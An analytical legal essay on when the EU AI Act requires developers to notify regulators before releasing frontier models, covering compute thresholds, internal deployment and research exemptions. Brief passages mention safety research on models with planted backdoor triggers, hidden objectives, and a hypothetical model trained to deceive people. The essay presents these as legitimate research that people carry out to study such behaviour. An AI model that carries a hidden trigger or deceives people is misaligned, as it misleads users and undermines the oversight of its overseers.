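# Advance notification of frontier AI models under laws that regulate release

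## Why notice before release is a legal problem

Advance notification is a developer's legal duty to tell a public authority about a powerful AI model before releasing it. The clearest example is Article 52 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. It applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many distinct tasks and serve as components in many products. Legislators wanted regulators to know about the most capable ones in advance. But the AI Act mainly regulates products on the market and leaves most earlier research and development alone, so a developer may reasonably ask whether it must notify anyone before it has supplied anything.

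### From planning to release

Release comes late in a model's development. The developer first decides roughly how large the model will be and reserves the computing power to train it. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Staff then collect and filter the training data. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining.

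In post-training, the developer refines the base model, for instance by training it on selected examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The developer alternates this with testing until the results are satisfactory. The same report found that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use, and less from model size alone.

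Companies often start using a model internally before post-training has ended. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and that Anthropic gave its own staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while late-stage training was still under way. Some internal models are never released. Companies may use them for ordinary office tasks, or to design and train the next generation of models. Internal use is commonly followed by a period of limited access, when private customers or a few outside testers may try the model. General release comes next, through an app, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or as weights that anyone can download. The distinction between internal use and limited access isn't always clear, because some writers still call a model internal when a handful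 of outside experts can use it.

The stages also overlap, so it is hard to say on which day a model comes into existence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) (the Guidelines) are a non-binding statement of how the Commission reads the Act. Under the Guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. A rule requiring notice "before release" could therefore refer to any of several dates, many months apart.

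### Training compute as a proxy

For an early date, a legislator needs a measure that exists early. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the size of the model and with the quantity of data. For the usual kind of language model a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters (mostly the adjustable weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, C comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put the model just over the line in the AI Act. Above 10^25 FLOP the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and belongs to the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short.

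The main advantage of training compute as a measure is that the developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas testing capabilities requires a model and counting users requires a released one. Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, adds that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it. He considers it an imperfect proxy for risk, but the most suitable metric at present for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention.

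*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The counting rules also leave some compute out. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one (a technique called distillation) need not count the compute used to train the large one. The total also excludes compute used while a model answers questions, although much recent progress has come from there. A model may therefore be much more capable than its compute total suggests. The reverse happens when a developer spends a great deal of compute on a mediocre model.

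Compute can still serve as a first filter. Heim would use it to trigger notification and closer scrutiny, then use evaluations of the model to choose safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. If that is right, a compute threshold can justify asking a developer for information, but it is a weak reason to delay a release.

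### Notice, standstill and approval

A regulator can make three different demands before a release. Under a duty of notice only, the developer files its information and may proceed without waiting. The authority gains knowledge and time, but it needs some other power to act if it objects to what it reads. Under notice with a standstill, the developer files and then waits for a set period. In American merger law, for example, the parties to a large merger notify the competition authorities and ordinarily wait thirty days, after which they may complete the deal unless the authorities have asked for more information or gone to court. Under an approval regime, the developer may not proceed until the authority, or a body acting for it, consents. If the authority does not respond, a merger can therefore go ahead once the standstill expires, but a product that needs approval stays off the market.

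The AI Act requires something close to approval for certain high-risk AI systems, which must pass an assessment by an independent body before they go on the market. (A "system" under the Act is a usable product, such as ChatGPT, built from one or more models and other software.) The Act has no such requirement for general-purpose models. Article 52 requires only notice, and does not oblige a developer to pause training or delay a launch while the Commission reviews the notification.

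Advance notification is milder than a standstill or an approval requirement, but it is harder to fit into a law about releases. Standstills and approval requirements delay an event, and the release is the natural event to delay, so both fit easily into a statute that governs the supply of products. Article 52 ties the duty to notify to a forecast about computing power, which may come true long before there is any product to supply.

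### The AI Act's structure and dates

European product law, such as the rules for toys and machinery, places duties on whoever puts goods on the market and lets authorities inspect those goods and order them withdrawn. The AI Act follows this pattern for AI systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states' governments added one, Chapter V, during the negotiations, and it uses the product-law vocabulary of the rest of the Act. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

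Every provider under Chapter V must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce them. The Commission acknowledges in its Guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

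Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the original provision, shows that Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but that the article on fines for providers of general-purpose models did not take effect then. That article and the Commission's powers to investigate providers took effect on 2 August 2026. In the year between, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

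The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, did not change any of these three dates. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but does not change the point of Article 113 that sets when Chapter V applies. It also does not amend the definition of a general-purpose AI model, the rule that applies the Act to providers of such models, or the exclusions for research. The duty to notify is likewise unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a consolidated version dated the day the Omnibus took effect.

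Two changes in the Omnibus relate indirectly to advance notification. The first puts the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and lets it inspect premises and records, but these new powers apply to systems rather than models. The second rewrites the provision on codes of practice and removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the Union. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models therefore stays voluntary unless the Commission uses another provision of the Act.

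### The puzzle, and why anyone wants early notice

The scope of the AI Act is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 52. Under Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in its current form, the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Article 52 requires notice within two weeks after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the condition "will be met". A developer halfway through pre-training has not yet placed the model on the market. If it is not yet a provider, it owes no notice, and the words "will be met" have little effect. If it does owe notice, the Act binds it during a period that the rest of the text seems to leave unregulated. The European Commission favours the second reading, and its *General FAQ* describes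 a duty to notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", but the Commission's opinion does not bind a court.

Legislators explained why they wanted early notice in recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. They reasoned that training takes planning and an upfront allocation of compute, so developers can tell before it ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Their notice then helps the AI Office anticipate the release and lets the office and the developer start talking.

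A few months' warning gives a regulator time to find people who can test the model, which matters because outside evaluators are still developing their methods, as the Commission noted in 2025. The regulator can also ask which tests the developer has planned while there is still time to add one. The case for early notice is strongest for models with downloadable weights, because no authority can recall the copies after release. Developers could also benefit, because a dispute over whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class is easier to handle during training than in launch week.

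A more general argument for notice comes from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments risk making useless or harmful rules if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Requiring notice is a modest response to this dilemma, since it gives officials information without forbidding anything. Things can also go wrong before release when a company relies on a model internally for half a year.

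Developers can object to the burden, the loss of secrecy and the interference with research. The burden looks slight, because a notice consists mainly of a compute estimate and an explanation of how the developer reached it, and few companies train models on this scale. But training plans change, and a company that gives notice based on a forecast may later have to explain why the model was smaller than expected or never appeared.

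Confidentiality is a more serious concern. Any competitor would want to know the size and timing of a training run, and an authority that receives notices from every leading developer holds all their plans in one place. The Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential and to protect trade secrets when it publishes its list of systemic-risk models. These duties address the legal concern but do little to ease the fear of a leak.

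The objection from research is the hardest to dismiss. The Commission has shown some sympathy for it. When it set a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as its rough test for whether a model is general-purpose, it raised the number from its consultation draft after finding that academics and non-profit groups had trained several of its smaller examples purely for research. Hardly any university could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so at that level the objection applies mainly to company laboratories. A firm might train a very large model to test an idea and then shelve it, and an early duty to notify would have made it report a model it never released. Legislators also excluded models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

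## When a model counts as placed on the market

That exclusion ends when the developer places the model on the market. On the ordinary reading, the rest of Chapter V starts to apply then too. Both dates therefore depend on a phrase from product law, which suits goods that leave a factory for a shop on a particular day. A language model may reach the developer's own staff in spring, a few customers in summer and the public in autumn, and it is not obvious which of these steps counts.

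### The definition

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying a system or model "for distribution or use on the Union market", with or without payment, as part of a commercial activity.

The Act does not define "supply". Pistillo infers that it means "making available", because several other EU product laws, including the medical devices regulation, define "making available" as supply. The inference is fair but circular, and it doesn't settle whether a company can supply something to itself, which is what most of the argument about internal deployment is about.

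A provider places each model on the market only once, when it first supplies that model. The European Commission counts later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so releasing a refined version six months later does not count as a new placing on the market. If a developer lets a few European customers use a model before the official launch, the model is placed on the market when those customers get access.

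Whether a model is placed on the Union market depends on where it is supplied. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers from any country, and a provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market. The Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its manual on EU product rules, says that supply counts only when the product is intended for end use on the Union market. It is unclear how a court would apply this to software on a remote server.

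The Act also leaves "commercial activity" undefined. The Blue Guide defines it as providing goods in a business-related context. A non-profit organisation can meet that test, depending on how regularly it supplies the goods, their characteristics and its intentions. A company that gives its chatbot away is still supplying it in a business-related context. Under the EU's 2024 directive on product liability, a price, or personal data given in exchange, is a sign that a supply of software is commercial, but the AI Act requires neither.

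A company is a provider under Article 3(3) only if it places on the market a model that it developed or had developed. Under the Guidelines, a company that commissions a model from another and then places it on the market is the provider. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator. On the ordinary reading, a laboratory that trains a model but never supplies it is not a provider, however large the model.

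### Putting into service

The Act's second trigger, putting into service, applies to systems. Article 3(11) defines it as the supply of an AI system for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The intended purpose is whatever use the provider has in mind, so a company that builds a tool for its own staff can easily meet that part of the definition.

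*Article 2* of the EU AI Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it expressly covers own use of systems. It applies to providers of general-purpose models only if they place those models on the market. On a quick reading, a company could therefore use its own model internally indefinitely without coming under Chapter V.

It is difficult to say when a model has been placed on the market because hardly anyone uses a model on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes recital 97's explanation that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A file of weights is a model, but it becomes part of a system once engineers attach a chat window or give it tools and permission to run code. A company that supplies that system to its staff in Europe has arguably put the system into service, which leaves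 open whether the model inside it has also been placed on the market.

### The Commission's examples and the internal-use exception

Recital 97 mentions four ways to place a model on the market: through a library, through an application programming interface (API), as a direct download, or as a physical copy. The Guidelines give nine examples, including these four. A provider may also offer the model through a cloud service, copy it onto a customer's own infrastructure, or build it into a web chatbot or a mobile app. In each of these eight cases the model reaches someone outside the company, and the Guidelines specify that it must do so for the first time.

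Unlike the others, the Commission's ninth example covers models that the provider uses only internally. The Commission regards such a model as placed on the market if its work either is essential to a product or service that outsiders receive or affects people's rights in the Union. An online shop that uses its own model to decide which customers receive refunds would probably fall within the example, as would an employer that uses its own model to sort job applications, even though neither has released the model. The Commission warns that all nine examples are subject to case-by-case assessment, and Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls the clarifications useful but "not in themselves sufficient".

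The Commission based this example on an exception in recital 97. The obligations for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. In the Guidelines, the Commission infers that internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to such a product or service or if it affects rights. This doesn't strictly follow, because a rule that exempts some internal uses does not prove that all the others amount to placing on the market. But the exception would serve little purpose if internal use could never count, which gives the Commission's reading some support.

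The next sentence of the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, which matters more for advance notification, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they might do. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the Guidelines, treats this as a third condition: a provider can rely on the internal-use exception only if its model is not a systemic-risk model. A company could then use a small model for its own paperwork without any duties under Chapter V, but not one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

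That reading is natural, but a developer could dispute it. "Relevant obligations" may mean only the obligations that already apply to a model on the market, in which case the sentence does not help decide whether a model is on the market. The Guidelines do not repeat the third condition in their example of internal processes, so it is hard to tell how firmly the Commission still holds to it.

### Two arguments for covering internal deployment

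Pistillo's chapter is part of a legal commentary. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) says the commentary's contributors aim to set out the strongest arguments on each side and to say openly when they favour one. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, but he leans towards the view that it usually does, and he gives two arguments for that view as it applies to models.

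"Supply for use" can be read broadly enough to cover a company supplying a model to its own staff, because the definition does not specify who must use the model. Under the Blue Guide, the supply need only take place in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation treats goods meant for use in the trader's own business as part of a commercial activity. A company that gives its engineers a model to speed up their work is plainly acting in a business-related context. If some of those engineers are in Europe, the company has arguably made the model available for use on the Union market. The Guidelines' example of internal processes seems to support this reading.

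This stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, since few people would say that a bakery had put its bread on the market because the bakers ate some. Pistillo admits the doubt about natural meaning. He also argues that if internal use counted as placing on the market, putting into service would add almost nothing, apart from uses with no connection to business. He notes too that Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union" while Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market", which suggests that the legislators meant the second phrase to involve more than physical presence.

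A critic could add that the definition of putting into service mentions own use and the definition of making available does not, which suggests that the legislators left it out deliberately. The Blue Guide, which Pistillo relies on for the meaning of commercial activity, also lists products made for one's own use among those not placed on the market, although particular laws may still cover them. Pistillo answers that his reading stays close to the wording of Articles 3(9) and 3(10), but he accepts that interpreters may reject it because it weakens the distinction between the two triggers. For models used only inside a company, the critic's argument is stronger.

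Pistillo finds his other argument more persuasive. It relies on recital 97, which covers companies that build their own models into their own systems. If such a company makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. Pistillo observes that frontier companies rarely deploy a model on its own internally, because to be of much use in research it needs computing power, access to the company's code and permission to act. His example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and used to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of those same models. An agent of this kind is a system, so a company that supplies it for its own use in the Union has put it into service, and the underlying model therefore counts as placed on the market.

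Pistillo reads recital 97 as treating integration as one way of placing a model on the market. He therefore sees no conflict with Article 2(1)(a), which makes placing on the market the only trigger for models, or with the recital's statement that the obligations begin once a model is on the market. He speculates that the legislators saw no need to add "putting into service" for general-purpose models because the rule on integration already covered that case.

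Pistillo also argues that it would be odd for the Act to ignore general-purpose models used internally, along with the systems built on them. The Act would then regulate an internal tool built on a narrow and fairly harmless model, but not one built on the company's most capable model. He concedes that this result might fit the view of the commentators Van Eecke and Regenhardt that the duties for models are a "light" version of those for systems. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because a court could leave the model outside Chapter V and still apply the rules on systems to the tool, which would remove most of the oddity.

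A more serious weakness is that the rule on integration appears only in recital 97. The Court of Justice allows recitals to clarify a provision but not to depart from it. Pistillo cites both principles and uses the second to reject a phrase in recital 109 that would widen the exclusion for scientific research. A developer could use the same principle against recital 97, arguing that a company that has supplied nothing to anyone else has placed nothing on a market. Pistillo's best answer is that recital 97 explains a vague term and contradicts nothing in the articles. A court could reasonably accept or reject that answer.

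The internal-use exception is the other obstacle. Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote, although it would defeat much of his argument for most models, because a company's private coding assistant or legal search tool may well be a purely internal process. For systemic-risk models, his case depends heavily on the Commission's third condition. If that condition holds, the exception does not apply to the models that Article 52 covers.

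His position has also become more precise. In 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, a summary of an earlier version of the chapter. In that summary, the Act applies to a general-purpose model once the developer integrates it into a system. The 2026 chapter adds that the company must also put that system into service, which is closer to the recital. On this reading, a model that never becomes part of a working system is not covered until release, and Pistillo expects few models of any practical importance to fit that description.

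If his argument is right, a model counts as placed on the market earlier, by about half a year in a case like GPT-4's. That date would still come after pre-training, when the staff have no finished model to use, so a duty to notify during training needs a different legal basis. The research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) could also leave some internal models out of scope.

### Hard cases

The definition of placing a model on the market does not require releasing it to the general public. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when its developer copies it onto one customer's own machines, or first makes it available to a business in the Union that will build a product on it. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in October 2026, only selected users had access to the model. If even one of them was a customer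 in the Union with the right to use the model in its work, Google had very probably placed it on the market. Calling the access a preview or providing it for free would not change this.

Giving a model to outside testers is harder to classify. A laboratory that lends a model to a few specialists to look for dangerous behaviour is still finishing the product, and the Blue Guide does not treat the transfer of pre-production units for testing as placing on the market. But some testers are also future customers, and they may start to rely on the model for ordinary work during the test. The Guidelines contain no example of this, and a court would have to look at what the developer intended.

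If only a company's staff use a model, and nobody has built it into a system, it has not been placed on the market even on Pistillo's preferred argument. If the company has built the model into an internal system but all the users are in California, the system is not in own use "in the Union", so the recital's rule on integration does not apply. Article 2(1)(c) might still apply to the *system* if staff in Europe use its output, for instance when a research agent in California produces findings for a team in Paris. However, that provision concerns systems and does not make the models inside them count as placed on the market.

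The Commission's example of essential internal processes complicates the Californian case, because only its second half, on people's rights, expressly mentions the Union. One might read the first half as covering a model that stays in the United States but is essential to a service that Europeans buy. Some European connection must be necessary, since the example illustrates placing on the *Union* market, but the Guidelines do not explain what kind is sufficient.

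The meaning of "essential" is also uncertain when the internal process is AI research. A company may use an unreleased model to design its next commercial model, write training data for it or check its answers. On a broad reading, this process is essential for providing the eventual product, which might not exist without the unreleased model. On a narrower reading, "essential" covers only what a company needs to keep an existing service running, and research for a future product is too remote. The narrower reading is closer to ordinary usage, but it would exclude some of the internal models that worry safety researchers most.

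Pistillo's argument is strongest for an internal coding agent used by employees in the Union. The European Commission treats AI agents as systems and notes that general-purpose models typically underlie them. Suppose an American developer gives such an agent to all its engineers, including those in Dublin. Pistillo thinks the staff in the Union could count as deployers, which would bring the use of the agent within the Act, though being a deployer carries no duties under Chapter V. The duties for models depend on whether the developer has put the agent into service. The argument that it has is strong if the Dublin engineers use the agent daily, but weaker if they are only trying out a prototype, because the definition of putting into service requires use for the intended purpose.

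The result then depends on recital 97. If the model inside the agent is below the threshold for systemic risk and the engineers use it to tidy up internal scripts, the exception for purely internal processes very likely applies. If they use it to write and maintain the code of a product on sale, the process may be essential to that product and the exception may not apply. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission's questions and answers imply that the exception does not apply. The developer could then defend itself only by disputing the recital's authority or by arguing that "in the Union" means something other than a user's location. Pistillo regards the meaning of that phrase as unsettled.

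A developer that releases a model only in the United States does not place it on the Union market by supplying American customers. If a few Europeans get round a regional block, the Blue Guide's emphasis on intended end use supports the developer's position that it has not supplied the Union market. But if an American customer builds the model into an app and sells the app in the Union, the Guidelines treat the model as placed on the Union market and its developer as the provider, unless the developer has excluded distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way".

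If the developer has clearly excluded the Union, the Guidelines make the app company the provider of the model. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for the model, but the rule fits poorly with Article 3(3), which defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed. The app company has done neither, and it probably lacks the information about training that a provider is supposed to hold. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act. That is a sensible aim, but a court might not accept it as a substitute for the part of the definition that concerns development.

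Downloadable weights are the clearest case in most respects. A developer that uploads a model to a public repository for download in the Union has placed it on the market, even if the download is free. The developer is the provider, not the repository's owner. The rest of the Act supports counting free releases. It exempts providers of certain open-source models from some paperwork, which would be pointless if free releases did not count, and it does not extend that exemption to systemic-risk models.

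A university that publishes weights so that other scientists can check its results may not be engaged in a commercial activity, but a company that publishes them to attract customers almost certainly is. Non-profit laboratories with corporate sponsors are harder to classify, and the Blue Guide leaves them to case-by-case judgment. It is also unclear whether a developer has placed a model on the Union market if the licence forbids European use but anyone can download the file. The Guidelines accept a clear exclusion of the Union market when a product reaches Europe through another company, but they do not address a developer whose own upload remains open to Europeans. Such a developer would have difficulty arguing that it had kept the model off the Union market.

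## What the research and development exclusions cover

Three separate provisions of the AI Act exclude research and development from its scope, and each covers something different.

| Provision | What it excludes | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | An object: a model or system built and used only for scientific research, with its output | No time limit | Any other purpose; probably also publication |
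| Article 2(8) | An activity: research, testing or development on a model or system | Until release | Placing on the market or putting into service |
| Article 3(63) | A category: models in use for research, development or prototyping do not count as general-purpose models | Until release | Placing on the market |

A developer that does not qualify for one exclusion may qualify for another. For example, a company that plans to sell its model cannot use Article 2(6), but Article 2(8) covers its work until release.

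### Models built only for science

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act any model or system "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose". The exclusion applies to the model itself rather than to a stage of its development or use, so it does not expire. Linguists could spend ten years using a model built solely for their own experiments without coming under the Act.

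Pistillo takes "specifically" and "sole" in Article 2(6) to mean that the developer must have built the model for science and must use it for nothing else. The exclusion does not cover a commercial chatbot that a company lends to a biology project, because the company built it for customers. Recital 25 confirms that any other system remains subject to the Act even if people use it for research.

The exclusion is less clear if the biologists build a special tool around the commercial model. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that "or" might let one qualify without the other. Another chapter of the same commentary disagrees. At most, the exclusion should cover the tool but not the model inside it. Otherwise, a company could exempt its leading model from the Act by building one scientific tool on top of it.

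The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which Article 2(8) excludes only temporarily. Pistillo draws the boundary using two criteria from EU chemicals law, scale and purpose. On his reading, scientific research takes place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions and does not aim to improve a company's models, products or training methods.

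Pistillo's best examples come from AI safety. Researchers create "model organisms" by deliberately training models to show a dangerous trait they want to study. One group planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in its models, then applied safety training to see whether the behaviour survived. Another trained a model with a hidden objective, then tried to uncover it through audits. Pistillo also includes research into how models compute their answers. For example, OpenAI experimented on models resembling the outdated GPT-2, forcing most of the weights to zero to make the computations easier to disentangle. By contrast, research into using a company's chips better, or into a training method that fixes weaknesses in its current systems, would be product-oriented.

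Pistillo doubts that scale is a good test of whether work counts as scientific research. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider are done on a large scale, and about 3,000 people signed one of the papers announcing the Higgs boson. The EU's data protection law also describes scientific research without mentioning scale, and includes applied and privately funded work. Purpose is better supported as a test, since Article 2(6) mentions purpose but not scale.

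A purpose test is harder to apply, however. A company's researchers may discover a new way for models to learn with no product in mind, and a year later their colleagues may build the next commercial model on it. Kostov (2026) observes that requiring a sole purpose can make even a complete exclusion look too weak to protect scientific freedom. Working for a company does not in itself disqualify a researcher. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, report that some commentators think work at a unit such as Google Health could sometimes count as scientific.

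### What Article 2(8) adds

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its release, whatever the developer's motive. Recital 25 also covers product-oriented work, so a company's work on a commercial product is excluded until launch, just as a university's research is. Under the same recital, a system that results from the research must still comply with the Act once it goes on the market or into service.

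According to her department at the University of Tübingen, the law professor Michèle Finck argued in a 2025 editorial in *GRUR International*, "In Search of the Lost Research Exemption", that the Act's research exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, and called for clearer guidance. Article 2(8) is a good example of the difficulty. It excludes work before release, but on the ordinary reading the duties for general-purpose models begin only at release, so for these models it appears to exclude nothing.

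Article 2(8) may only restate what the Act's general scope already implies, although courts usually prefer a reading that gives each provision some effect. Pistillo comes close to calling it redundant when he describes it as fully consistent with that scope and not an exception to it. The drafting history gives him some support. Wernick and Meding recount that nobody reviewed the Act's impact on academic research beforehand, and that critics attacked early drafts for having no research exemption. Legislators may have wanted to reassure scientists, even if that meant some repetition.

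Some of the Act's rules apply before release. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of emotion recognition, and it covers the use of a system as well as its supply. An engineer who tests a prototype of such a system in a laboratory is arguably using it. Article 2(8) gives the engineer a defence that the ordinary definitions do not.

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which usually happens before a product goes on sale. Legislators had no reason to make this exception unless they thought the Act could apply to work before release.

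Article 2(8) may also protect a provider from penalties for its conduct before its model was on the market. If a regulator later wanted to penalise it for failing to assess the model's risks during pre-training, the provider could reply that the Act did not apply to that activity when it took place. The provider would still have to describe the training afterwards, as the rules on technical documentation require. Wernick and Meding point out that in practice companies have to start planning for compliance during research and development.

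Article 2(8) therefore matters mainly for AI systems. It adds little for general-purpose models because the definition of a provider already implies mostly the same exclusion, unless a duty in Chapter V starts before a model is placed on the market, as the one in Article 52 appears to.

### The exception inside the definition

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model but excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. This exclusion goes further than Article 2(8), which does not change a model's classification. A model outside the definition cannot be a systemic-risk model either, however much compute its developer has used on it.

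The exception ends when the developer places the model on the market. Putting the model into service does not end the exception, at least not directly, because Article 3(63) refers only to placement on the market.

Wernick and Meding suspect that the main research exception for general-purpose models is in the definition, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI models" without mentioning general-purpose ones. That is possible, but the Act regulates few other models, so the two articles would exclude little if they didn't cover general-purpose models.

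They also find a separate exception for systemic-risk models in recital 97, covering use before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The sentence they rely on more likely explains Article 3(63), since it concerns what the definition should cover. On either reading, the word "sole" in the recital means that a company would lose the exception if it used an unreleased model both for research and to answer its staff's legal questions. Article 3(63) itself has no such limit, and the company could argue that a recital cannot add one.

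The words "used for research" are also ambiguous. They may refer to a model that researchers are working *on* or one they are working *with*. Article 2(8) avoids the problem by covering activity "regarding" a model. If the exclusion in the definition covers models that researchers work with, a company could keep a finished model in its laboratories for years as a research tool without having a general-purpose model in the legal sense.

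### From planning to safety testing

In its 2025 summary of Pistillo's argument, Apollo Research placed planning, pre-training and post-training all outside the Act. Pistillo's 2026 chapter leaves open whether Article 2(8) covers "all, or only some" of them.

The broader reading fits the text better. Article 2(8) covers "any" development activity, and it is hard to define "development" in a way that leaves out training the model. Recital 25 expressly includes product-oriented development, which makes it hard to argue that large training runs fall outside the exclusion because they are industrial production rather than research.

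Planning, which includes choosing an architecture, running small trials and preparing data, is the easiest step to classify. Other laws still apply, as recital 25 makes clear, so a developer cannot use Article 2(8) as a defence against a claim that it collected its training data in breach of copyright or data protection law.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers post-training until release, but developers often continue post-training afterwards. The Commission treats an updated version as the same model, so work on an update no longer takes place "prior to" release and is not covered. A successor that begins with a new pre-training run would be a new model, and the exclusion would cover work on it until its own release.

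Article 2(8) also mentions testing. The exclusion plainly covers a company whose own staff search an unreleased model for dangerous abilities or measure how often it refuses harmful requests. It should also cover outside specialists who do this work under controlled conditions, provided that they are testing the model and have not begun to use it as customers.

Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporarily trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A company that asks doctors to assess invented cases with an unreleased diagnostic tool is still doing laboratory testing, but it loses the protection if the doctors use the tool on their own patients, even if everyone calls the exercise a trial. The Act has separate conditions for such trials of high-risk systems.

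Without this limit, a developer could expose the public to a product indefinitely and call it a test. However, *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on the website HealthManagement, points out that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred in modern AI research. For example, a chatbot is intended for conversation, so almost any conversation with an ordinary user resembles real use, whether it takes place in a company's offices or at home.

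The limit on real-world testing also has a gap for general-purpose models, because the definition of such testing refers only to systems. If a developer gives a thousand members of the public a trial version of its chatbot, Article 2(8) does not exempt the test of the system. The model falls under Chapter V only if the developer has also placed it on the market. The developer probably has, but that depends on the definition of supply, not on the rule about testing.

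### Four cases

Suppose a company trains a small model to deceive people in staged conversations, so that its researchers can look for signs of deception inside the model. The exclusion in Article 2(6) probably covers the model while only the researchers use it. Even without the exclusion, the Commission would probably not regard it as a general-purpose model if its training compute is below 10^23 FLOP.

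The answer is less certain if the company makes the deceptive model by fine-tuning a commercial one. The company developed the original for sale, and the two might count as one model under the Commission's view. A court could sensibly treat the experimental copy as a separate model with its own purpose, but Article 2(6) does not require this. The company would also weaken its case by using the deceptive model to tune a monitoring product it sells.

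A commercial pre-training run cannot fall under Article 2(6), because the company intends to sell the result. Article 2(8) very probably covers the run. The exception in Article 3(63) fits less well, because it applies to models used for research or development, and a half-trained model is what development produces. A court would probably disregard this difference, because the exception also mentions prototyping. Still, the literal wording gives the Commission some room to argue that a very large model can be a general-purpose model while still in training, which would help its case for early notice.

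If the company abandons the model after training, it never makes the release that would end the exclusions. Article 2(8) covers the work throughout, and no rule requires the company to show that the model failed.

Using an unreleased model to automate research on its successor raises the hardest questions. Pistillo stresses that Article 2(8) covers research *on* a model before it goes into use, not research done with the model's help. The exclusion therefore covers the successor while it is in development, but it stops covering the system doing the research once the company puts that system into service.

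Article 2(6) would not help the company much either, because research meant to produce a better commercial model is product-oriented, and a model that can automate such research can usually do many other things. Pistillo also raises the possibility that "scientific research and development" refers to scientific projects more broadly and not to AI research at all.

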